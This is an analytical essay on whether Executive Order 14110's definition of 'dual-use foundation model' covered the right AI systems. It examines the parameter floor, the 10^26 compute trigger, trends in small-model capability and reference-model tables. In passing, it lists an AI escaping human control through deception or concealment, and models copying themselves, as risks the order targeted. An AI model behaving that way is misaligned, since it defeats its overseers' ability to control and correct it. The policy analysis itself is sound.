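# Did Executive Order 14110's definition of "dual-use foundation model" cover the right AI systems?

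## What the order defined, and what it would mean to get it right

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was his administration's main directive on artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Executive orders chiefly instruct federal agencies, so most of this one assigned them tasks with deadlines, such as studies, guidance, visa changes and screening rules for synthetic DNA. A few of these tasks concerned a single class of AI, named the "dual-use foundation model" in section 3(k). The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications.

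Critics argue that the definition left out dangerous systems, included harmless ones, and did not match the training-compute figure that determined in practice who had to report. Some of these disputes depend on a word or two, so any assessment starts with the definition's wording.

### The wording

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applies the term "dual-use foundation model" only to an "AI model", meaning the component of a system that turns inputs into outputs using computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. In a product such as ChatGPT, the model is the trained core, without the website, filters and search tools around it. The first of the definition's two sentences sets five conditions the model must meet.

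The model must be "trained on broad data". Training automatically adjusts a model's internal numbers, over many examples, to improve its outputs. The order does not define "broad", but the word plainly includes text gathered from much of the public web and excludes a hospital's archive of chest X-rays.

Under the order, a dual-use foundation model "generally uses self-supervision", which means that the training program hides part of the data and adjusts the model until it predicts the hidden part well. An example from the research literature is filling the gap in "I like ___ sprouts". Because nobody has to label the data by hand, developers can train on trillions of words. The word "generally" weakens the condition so much that it is hard to think of a model the condition alone would exclude.

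Under the order's definition, a dual-use foundation model "contains at least tens of billions of parameters". This is the definition's only numerical condition. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and they determine the model's output for a given input. The order calls each one a "model weight". OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

To meet the order's definition, a model must be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". A chatbot that translates, writes code and explains tax forms easily meets this condition, but a program that only predicts how proteins fold probably doesn't.

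The last condition is the capability clause. The model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance", and the tasks it performs well carry a serious risk to security, to the country's economic security, or to public health or safety. The usual way to modify a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Three examples of risk follow:

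- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against many kinds of target;
- escaping human control or oversight by deception or concealment.

The words "such as by" introduce the list, so a model could qualify through some other serious risk.

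Under the closing sentence, a model still meets the definition if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the unsafe capabilities. Refusing every question about nerve agents therefore doesn't exempt a chatbot if the underlying model has the knowledge to answer.

Section 3(k) does not mention training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A single multiplication, such as 3.5 × 7.1, counts as one operation. This total differs from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Section 4.2(b) uses training compute as an interim test for the reporting duty, with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

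### Stanford's definition and the drafters' additions

About half of the order's definition comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a paper by more than a hundred Stanford researchers (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021). They coined the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data, "generally using self-supervision at scale", that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that these systems are unfinished. They meant a base that others build on, by fine-tuning it or just giving it instructions in plain language.

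The order's drafters kept the Stanford definition's broad data, self-supervision (qualified by "generally") and wide range of uses. They replaced "at scale" with a parameter count and added danger, which the Stanford definition does not mention. Researchers still use "foundation model" without either change. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), for example, gives broad data, self-supervision and adaptability as the three distinguishing features.

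The order also made a smaller change, to the role of adaptability. The Stanford group treated adaptability as part of what made something a foundation model, and used it to describe how useful the model was as a base. In the order, the general condition became "is applicable", and adaptation moved to the capability clause, as "could be easily modified". The drafters used it there to measure how dangerous a model might become in someone else's hands.

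The additions narrowed the class a great deal. BERT, a Google language model with a few hundred million parameters, was one of the Stanford paper's three leading examples of a foundation model, but it is far below the order's minimum size. GPT-2 is also below the minimum.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that the order applied the label "dual-use" to what was really a definition of general-purpose models. That fairly describes the first four conditions but overlooks the capability clause, which is the only part that makes the class "dual-use". The paper objects more convincingly that the policy documents that require training on "large" or "broad" data never state how much data is enough, so a company that wants an exemption can argue that its training data doesn't qualify.

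### What depended on the term

The definition's most important use was in setting reporting requirements. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected both. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until official testing guidance existed, this meant the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on whether the model could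 copy itself.

The order did not require companies to get approval before releasing a model, as Paul Scharre pointed out in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of notes by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The order also did not say what would happen if officials read a company's report and thought its safety measures inadequate.

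The order assigned the testing guidance to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. Section 4.1 gave NIST until late July 2024 (270 days) to write red-teaming guidelines for AI developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", and to extend its secure software development guide to cover such models.

Section 4.6 set the same deadline for a study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The Commerce Department had to consult the public on dual-use foundation models with "widely available" weights and report to the President on their benefits, risks and possible regulation. The difficulty, according to the order, is that people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards.

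These uses depended on the definition to different degrees. For reporting, the compute trigger stood in for section 3(k) until the Commerce Department could write a better test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes these as two complementary definitions, a broad one that requires judgement and a placeholder that a company can check against its own records. NIST's work and the open-weights study had no placeholder, so they had to rely on the wording of section 3(k).

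### What follows from "and"

A model has to meet all five conditions. In the notation of sets, let B be the models trained on broad data, S those that fit the self-supervision condition, P those with enough parameters, W those with a wide range of uses, and K those that satisfy the capability clause. Then

covered models = B ∩ S ∩ P ∩ W ∩ K

where ∩ means "belonging to both". Intersecting a set with another set can leave it the same size or make it smaller. It can never make it bigger. So no clause of the definition brings any model in; each one can only keep models out.

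The same logic applied a year later to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the May 2024 version covered a model if it exceeded 10^26 training operations *or* could reasonably be expected to perform as well as models that did. The second test widened the bill's reach, making it less likely to miss models that should be covered. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a model only if it exceeded 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which narrowed the bill and made it less likely to cover models that shouldn't be.

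The two kinds of error in section 3(k) therefore have different causes. Under-inclusion occurs when even one clause is strict enough to leave out a dangerous system. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters would fall outside the class even if it could design a pathogen. Over-inclusion occurs only when a harmless model meets every clause, including the capability clause, which is itself a test of danger. If officials applied that clause accurately, hardly any harmless model would qualify, however loose the other four were.

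The size floor only excludes models, so it cannot bring harmless models with 70 billion parameters under the definition. A critic who complains that it does either thinks the capability clause is too loose or expects officials to skip that clause and go by size because size is easier to check. The second worry is reasonable, but it is about enforcement.

If the definition is too loose, the capability clause is the most likely place, because it contains the drafters' alternatives: "exhibits, *or* could be easily modified to exhibit"; security *or* economic security *or* public health; and, introduced by "such as by", weapons, cyberattacks *or* loss of control. Each alternative widens the set K, and a large, harmless, general-purpose model avoids the label only if it is outside K.

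Because a model had to meet every condition in the definition, fixing only one condition could still leave out dangerous models. For example, removing the size floor would not bring in a protein-design model with 7 billion parameters that could help someone make a toxin, because the model would still not apply across a wide range of contexts.

### Three standards for "the right systems"

Whether a definition is too strict or too loose depends on which systems it should cover, and people who argue about section 3(k) often have different systems in mind. The Institute for Law & AI's paper sorts the elements of such definitions into several types, three of which each correspond to a different standard for judging success.

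By the *danger standard*, the right systems are those that could do serious harm. The order's capability clause comes from this standard. A definition based on risk can be more precise because it can leave out a very capable model that demonstrably poses little threat. But according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, risk is even harder to measure than capability, and nobody can determine whether a model shows "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks as certainly as they can count the operations used to train it.

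By the *novelty standard*, the right systems are those whose abilities nobody yet knows. The precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency lists chemicals already in use and treats any others as new and subject to extra control. Under the same approach to AI, a model would leave the class once regulators understood it. GPT-4, for example, would have belonged in early 2023 but not now. Section 3(k) does not test for novelty, so a model that met the definition at release would continue to meet it indefinitely.

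Under the *early-identification standard*, the right systems are those that a rule can identify easily and while there is still time to act. Parameter count and training compute do well here because a developer chooses or can estimate them before training begins, while most capabilities can be measured only afterwards. This matters for section 4.2, which applied even to companies that only intended to develop a model, because a model that does not exist yet cannot be tested for bioweapons capabilities. The drawback is that size and compute are proxies. A rule built on compute uses compute to estimate capability and capability to estimate risk, so it is two steps removed from the risk it is meant to address.

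The danger standard has to come first, since the order's stated concern was serious risk and the other two standards would make little sense without it. But the novelty standard matters more under a reporting duty than it would under a ban, because a government asks for reports when it does not yet know which models are dangerous.

### What each kind of mistake costs

When a rule only requires reports, covering too many models does less harm than covering too few. A company with a harmless model has to spend staff time on paperwork and disclose some security arrangements, but it can still release the model on schedule. If the rule misses a dangerous model, officials may not learn of it until everyone else does, and if its weights are open, no one can recall them.

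A rough calculation makes the comparison clearer. Let *p* be the chance that a given model is dangerous, *b* the value of officials' learning about a dangerous model in time, and *c* the cost of a report. Covering the model is worthwhile when

*p* × *b* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *b*.

A definition that would be much too broad for licensing can be about right for reporting. Suppose, for illustration, that a report costs $1 million and that timely warning of a dangerous model is worth $1 billion. Then any model with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous is worth covering. If the company instead needs a licence, which delays release and costs it $100 million, and the warning is still worth $1 billion, the threshold rises to one in ten.

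That argument supports a broad definition, but *b* is a weak point in it. A warning is worth a lot only if somebody can act on it, and the order gave officials no power to hold back a model whose report alarmed them, though they could have talked to the company or used some other authority. The lack of an approval step therefore reduces the value of necessary reports as well as the burden of needless ones.

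Vagueness also harms companies well outside the intended class. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that when a rule's scope is uncertain, some firms comply needlessly out of caution and others break the rule without knowing it. Breadth that is harmless in a reporting rule may also do damage if a stricter law copies the definition. The 10^26 figure reappeared in California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety obligations as well as paperwork.

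The open-weights study is a special case because over-inclusion could have done harm indirectly. Studying too many models does almost no harm in itself, but the Commerce Department had to make regulatory recommendations at the end of the study, and restrictions on publishing weights would have affected every researcher who builds on a published model.

### Six reference models

Abstract arguments about the definition quickly go wrong, so it helps to test every clause on the same six systems, listed below, which differ in the respects that matter. Gemma 7B is a small open-weight model from Google. Llama 3 70B is a mid-sized model from Meta. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order. DeepSeek-V3 is a very large Chinese open-weight model that was cheap to train. The non-profit Arc Institute led the development of Evo 2, which was trained on DNA and does not converse. The Claude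 model represents the efficient systems of 2026.

The compute figures for Gemma and Llama are estimates that Gupta and colleagues collected. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or its training compute. Gupta and colleagues cite an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Scharre gives a similar figure in the CNAS notes, about 2 × 10^25, based on leaked information.

The DeepSeek-V3 and Evo 2 figures come from a standard rule of thumb that training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Tokens are the small units of data fed to a model, each a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

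DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, according to the developers' *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Only those active parameters count in the calculation. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives DeepSeek-V3's training data as 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, the same rule gives about 2.2 × 10^24.

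| Model | Developer and year | Weights | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Google, 2024 | Open | 7 billion (nominal) | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta, 2024 | Open | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | Closed | Undisclosed | About 2 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | Open | 671 billion (37 billion active per token) | 3.3 × 10^24 |
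| Evo 2 (larger version) | Arc Institute and partners, 2025 | Open | 40 billion | About 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Claude, a 2026 release | Anthropic, 2026 | Closed | Undisclosed | Under 10^26 |

The Claude entry has no version number because Anthropic has not matched the figure to particular models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. That total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Kaplan's statement covers Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and that the larger Mythos and Fable models used more.

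## The floor of tens of billions of parameters

A model must meet every clause of the definition, so the size floor can only exclude models, and it does harm only if one of the models it excludes is dangerous. Section 3(k) gives no reason for the number, so defenders of the floor have to supply their own. They would rely on three premises. Larger models tend to be more capable, so the dangerous ones are probably among them. Developers know a model's size before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. A floor also spares small developers from having to work out whether the vaguer clauses apply to them.

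### Larger models know more

Size predicts a model's knowledge very well. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions. The questions ranged from common knowledge to the year a little-known bridge opened. Model size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points.

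The likely explanation is that a model's size limits how many facts it can store. In earlier experiments, language models could store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters can hold at most about 40 billion bits, or 5 gigabytes. Better training methods don't seem to raise that limit. Li found that models from mid-2026 held no more factual knowledge than models of the same size from late 2023.

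Parameter count is a less reliable guide to reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that test reasoning as well as recall, size accounted for only 52% of the variation in scores across 30 models. Scores at a given size also rose by about 2 points a month, or about 24 points a year.

The dangers listed in the capability clause draw on both knowledge and reasoning. Finding and exploiting software flaws mostly takes reasoning. Making a pathogen also takes obscure facts, which a small model is less likely to contain, but a user can give the model documents that supply them. Gupta and colleagues cite a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that answered questions much worse than GPT-3.5 before it was trained to use retrieved documents, and better afterward. A small model's lack of knowledge is therefore a weaker safeguard than Li's results alone would suggest.

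### How fast small models have improved

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly small models were catching up with larger ones. They trained reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve relating size to test performance. They used the curve to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match another model's score, then divided that number by the other model's actual parameter count to get its "capability density". For example, a 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

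Across 29 open-weight models and five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, density grows about 12-fold in a year, so performance that requires 100 billion parameters one year requires about 8 billion the next. The model size needed for an ability could therefore fall from well above the order's floor to just below it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of tests, and it does not hold at all for Li's factual questions.

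In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight models that run on a single gaming graphics card lag behind the best models of any kind. They assumed that users compress each parameter to about half a byte, and they allowed for working memory, which limits the largest usable model to about 28 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090 card and 40 billion on its successor, the RTX 5090. They fitted one trend line to the top small models' scores and another to the frontier models' scores, and measured the lag as the average distance between the lines.

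The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 months on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and 6.3 months on a composite index that includes both. On LMArena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, it was 12.4 months. The LMArena figure may be more accurate, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

A cap of 28 or 40 billion parameters isn't the same as the order's floor, though, and most of the strongest small models in the study have more than 20 billion. The study's data allow a stricter test because they include models under 10 billion, which fall below the floor on any reading.

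| Model | Release | Parameters | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 version | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.2 billion | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 30% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Undisclosed | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61% |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4.2 billion | 61% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Undisclosed | 85% |

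Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing earns about 25%. Mistral 7B, released a month before Biden signed the order, scored below that. By mid-2025, an 8-billion-parameter model scored almost twice as high as GPT-4 had, with less than 1/200 of GPT-4's estimated parameters. Part of the gain comes from writing out long reasoning before answering, which takes more computation per question but no more parameters.

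GPQA Diamond doesn't measure dangerous abilities, and the largest models were still far ahead in 2025. But the danger standard concerns what a model can do, not how it ranks against others. If GPT-4's abilities warranted a report in 2023, the same abilities in a smaller model warranted one in 2025, unless officials had since learned that those abilities were harmless.

Longer training explains some of this progress. The ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens for each active parameter.

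Distillation, training a small "student" model on a large "teacher" model's outputs, explains more. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a Qwen model of the same size trained on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1, and the new model scored 62%. This success was fairly new. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues found that the common methods of distillation, and of pruning (deleting the less useful parameters), usually produced models with lower density than the originals.

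Distillation poses a problem for the order because the definition applies to each model separately. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the table was distilled from R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Even if officials had found that R1 met every clause, the smaller model would have been exempt because of its size.

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues stressed better data as the cause. Their main example was UniLSeg, a model that outlines objects in images. With 170 million parameters, it scored 81.7 on a standard test, against 73.4 for Google's PaliGemma, which has 3 billion. This is weak evidence against the order's floor, because both models are far below it and UniLSeg was built for this task, while PaliGemma is a general-purpose model. The later results for general-purpose chatbots are much stronger evidence. Gupta and colleagues also conceded that a model probably needs some minimum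 size to become fluent, after which better data helps more than extra parameters. That would justify some floor, but Hunyuan 4B suggests it should be no higher than a few billion parameters.

### A number that outsiders cannot check

The premise that size is known early is well founded, because training changes the parameters' values but not their number. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists parameter count among the objective, verifiable measures. The paper ranks training compute higher, because compute tracks performance more closely and is harder to manipulate, but it sees some use for parameter count as a backup. Section 3(k), however, makes parameter count a requirement, so having too few parameters is enough to exclude a model.

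Only a model's developer is sure to know its parameter count, and the companies behind the leading closed models don't publish theirs. Li's main purpose was to estimate these counts from outside, by inferring a model's size from how much it knows. The estimates have a margin of error of about threefold in either direction. For GPT-5.5, the range is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

This secrecy hardly matters for the leading models, because even the low ends of Li's ranges are far above the floor, but it does matter for the small, cheap models that the same companies sell. The smallest closed model in the study has an estimated 9 billion parameters, with a margin of error from 3 billion to 29 billion. Officials could have asked the company for the true figure, but researchers checking whether the rule worked would have had to guess.

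### Small models and small developers

The premise about small developers is mistaken because a model's size doesn't show the size of its developer. Epoch AI's list of models under 10 billion parameters includes releases from Meta, IBM, Tencent, Xiaomi and LG. But s1-32B, which has 33 billion parameters and meets the floor on any reading, came from a team at Stanford, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Contextual AI, a company. The team fine-tuned an existing Qwen model that was already that large.

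The floor helps a student or start-up that trains a small model from scratch. It also exempts some of the world's largest companies, and it does not help an academic group that builds on a large model published by someone else.

Lawmakers have more direct ways to protect small developers. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023*, which Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced in the House that December, would have applied only to providers whose model had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. Beyer's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* would give small and new businesses compliance guidance and three months without penalties.

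### Ten billion or twenty?

The order's phrase "at least tens of billions" sets a minimum without giving an exact number. The minimum could be 10 billion, where numbers of that magnitude begin, or 20 billion if the plural "tens" is taken literally to mean at least two tens. Gupta and colleagues used 10 billion when they compared the order with other policies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, didn't clarify the minimum, and its *Glossary* repeats the order's phrase.

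Capable models fall between the two figures. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, released in April 2025, has 15 billion parameters and scored 69% on GPQA Diamond, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released the same month.

The order also doesn't specify whether a mixture-of-experts (or sparse) model counts by all its parameters or only by the active ones, meaning those it uses for a given token. The two counts can be far apart, as they are for DeepSeek-V3. Most of its layers have 256 "routed experts", which are separate blocks of parameters, and one expert that all tokens share. For each token, a small scoring step rates the 256 and picks the best eight, which may differ from one token to the next. The model runs those eight, weights their outputs by score, and adds them to the shared expert's output.

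Eight out of 256 experts is one in 32. But the shared expert and several other parts of the network run every time, so the active fraction of the whole model is higher, at about one in 18 (37 billion of 671 billion parameters). DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the floor in both total and active parameters, whether the floor is 10 or 20 billion.

For other models, the result depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023, has 46.7 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). By active parameters, it would pass a floor of 10 billion but fail one of 20 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 31 billion parameters in total and only about 3 billion active, so it passes both floors by total parameters and fails both by active parameters. Its July 2025 version scored 71% on GPQA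 Diamond.

The order's wording favours counting all of a model's parameters. Section 3(k) refers to what a model "contains", and section 3(u), in the Federal Register text, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter "within an AI model" that helps determine its outputs. An expert that is inactive for one token is still within the model and helps determine the output for other tokens.

The evidence mostly supports counting total parameters rather than active ones. Among the sparse models in Li's study, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in knowledge, and active parameters for only 41%. The total somewhat overstates a sparse model's abilities. Epoch AI notes that sparse models outperform ordinary models with the same number of active parameters but fall short of ordinary models with the same total. For a reporting rule, overstating abilities is better than understating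 them, because a needless report is a small burden.

### The charge of arbitrariness

Gupta and colleagues call parameter count a "superficial, easy-to-obtain quantity that is ultimately a red herring". They point out that policies set different thresholds. The 2023 House bill is an example. Beyer and Eshoo introduced it less than eight weeks after Biden signed the order, and its definition of a "foundation model" follows section 3(k) almost word for word. It includes the same criteria of broad data, self-supervision and a wide range of contexts, nearly identical language about danger, including the phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit", and the same sentence about technical safeguards. But it covers models that *generally* contain at least 1 billion parameters, a threshold ten or twenty times lower than the order's.

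The documents' different purposes may explain some of the gap. The bill was mainly about copyright and openness about training data, and it relied heavily on limits on users and outputs to narrow its coverage. But its definition also included serious risks to security and public health, and neither text explains why a model that poses such risks should need at least 1 billion or 10 billion parameters to be covered. In the 2026 version, the sponsor kept the floor of 1 billion in the definition of a foundation model but made the risk wording one of four alternative grounds for covering a company.

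The standard reply is that every numerical threshold is arbitrary at the margin. Nobody can show that a driver becomes dangerous between 70 and 71 miles an hour, but speed limits are still useful because drivers and police can both measure speed. Likewise, a size floor is useful if it spares officials and developers the work of examining thousands of models that are very unlikely to matter, even if it doesn't perfectly separate safe models from dangerous ones.

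That is a good answer to the complaint that a 9.9-billion-parameter model falls outside the definition while a 10.1-billion-parameter model falls inside it. But it defends a sharp line, and "at least tens of billions" isn't sharp. The drafters accepted the crudeness of a numerical threshold without getting the certainty that normally compensates for it. The answer also doesn't address the disagreement between a floor of 1 billion and a floor of 10 billion, the range in which small chatbots now fall.

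The reply also depends on a given number of parameters indicating the same capability over time. A car at 70 miles an hour hits as hard as it did ten years ago, but a model with 8 billion parameters can do far more than one of the same size could in 2023. Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions for reporting regularly. Section 3(k) had no such provision for its parameter floor, so only a new order could have changed the floor.

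The floor was defensible in October 2023, even though a reporting rule should cover models with only a small chance of being dangerous. The best models under 10 billion parameters were then so weak that their chance of posing a serious risk was close to zero, so exempting them only saved paperwork. By 2025 that was no longer a safe assumption, and the floor could have exempted a dangerous model from reporting.

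### The reference models against the floor

| Model | Parameters | Passes the floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion (nominal) | No, on any reading |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | Yes |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Almost certainly |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | Yes, on either count |
| Evo 2 (larger version) | 40 billion | Yes |
| Claude, a 2026 release | Undisclosed | Almost certainly |

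GPT-4 would meet the floor even if Epoch AI's estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters were 50 times too high. Li's lowest estimate for a 2026 Claude Opus model is 74 to 753 billion parameters, for Opus 4.8. The true figure may well be higher, because Opus 4.8 often declines to answer, which lowers its score.

Only Gemma 7B falls below the floor, and excluding it did little harm. Gemma 1.1, a slightly improved version, scored 1,180 on LMArena, against 1,275 for the GPT-4 of June 2023. The DeepSeek student model that scored 61% on GPQA Diamond came out about a year after Gemma. It is roughly the same size, so the floor excludes it just as clearly.

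## Parameter count, training compute and who had to report

The definition's minimum parameter count had almost no effect on who had to report, because the reporting duty depended on training compute. Without the minimum, Google still would not have had to report on Gemma 7B, which used about 1/400 of the training compute that triggered reporting. The minimum mattered more for NIST's guidance and the open-weights study, because neither had a compute test.

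### The text of the compute trigger

Section 4.2(b) of the order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" that would make a model or a computing cluster subject to the reporting duty. Until the Secretary did so, reports were required for any model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and floating-point operations are arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part.

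Computing clusters had a separate interim reporting threshold, which covered networked machines in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The owner of a cluster that large had to report it even without training a model on it. The threshold is equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The AI Executive Order* (2023), a client alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs often achieve less than half the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

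The reporting duty covered companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. Without the word "potential", a company could have argued that it had nothing to report until it had finished a model and found it dangerous. The duty also covered training that a company had only planned, but the interim test used the words "was trained", which describe a finished model. The test can apply to planned training only if a company estimates the total compute in advance and reports when it expects to pass 10^26 operations.

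The order also left unclear what to count as an operation. It defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment", so storing a number might count. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. Whether this was one operation or two mattered more, because a company that counted it as one could have halved its total. Commerce's later draft rule resolved this ambiguity by counting it as two.

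A company could also stop training just short of the limit. Morrison Foerster expected some to do so, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the limits in American export controls.

### How far apart the two tests were

The rule of thumb for training compute shows why a size floor and a compute trigger select such different models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Morrison Foerster cites a figure of 3.14 × 10^23 from OpenAI's paper. The trigger is about 318 times higher.

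The size floor restricts *N* but not *D*. A model with 20 billion parameters passes the floor on either interpretation of "tens of billions". Training it on 400 billion tokens takes 6 × 20 billion × 400 billion, or 4.8 × 10^22, operations, about 1/2,000 of the trigger. To reach 10^26, a developer would need to train the same model on about 830 trillion tokens, 56 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

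That example has 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022 for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of compute. If a developer keeps to the ratio, *D* = 20*N* and the formula becomes

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

Setting *C* to 10^26 gives *N* ≈ 9.1 × 10^11, or about 900 billion parameters. By this measure, the smallest model that reached the reporting threshold would be 45 times as large as a 20-billion-parameter model.

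Many developers now use much more data than that. Llama 3 70B took an estimated 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which corresponds to about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. At that ratio, a model reaches the trigger with about 280 billion parameters, still 14 times the higher version of the floor.

| Model | Passes the size floor? | Training compute (operations) | Compared with 10^26 |
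|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No | 2.5 × 10^23 | 400 times below |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 6.3 × 10^24 | 16 times below |
| GPT-4 | Almost certainly | About 2 × 10^25 | 5 times below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 times below |
| Evo 2 (larger version) | Yes | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 45 times below, but 22 times above the biology figure |
| Claude, a 2026 release | Almost certainly | Under 10^26 | Below |

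Five of the six reference models pass the parameter floor, or almost certainly do, and none reaches the 10^26-operation threshold. The administration intended the threshold to miss the models of 2023. According to a *Time* report cited by Morrison Foerster, an official at the briefing on the order said it should miss current models but probably catch the next generation of leading ones.

### Three ways to fit the tests together

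The order doesn't explain how the compute trigger relates to section 3(k), and lawyers disagreed about it.

Compute may have replaced the definition for reporting purposes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* takes this view, calling training compute "the sole test" for general-purpose models and describing the trigger as both necessary and sufficient. On this reading, whether a company had to report on such a model depended only on whether training it took more than 10^26 operations, not on how dangerous it was. The phrase "any model" supports this reading, since no further condition follows it. But all the information that companies had to supply under section 4.2(a) concerned "dual-use foundation models", a term that section 3 defines for the whole order.

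Morrison Foerster noticed this inconsistency a week after Biden signed the order. The firm suggested an explanation: any model above the compute threshold "necessarily is" a dual-use foundation model, which would remove the inconsistency. That was a fair prediction about the next few chatbots, but it doesn't have to be true of every model. A large amount of training makes a model likely to be big and capable without guaranteeing a wide range of uses or any skill at dangerous tasks.

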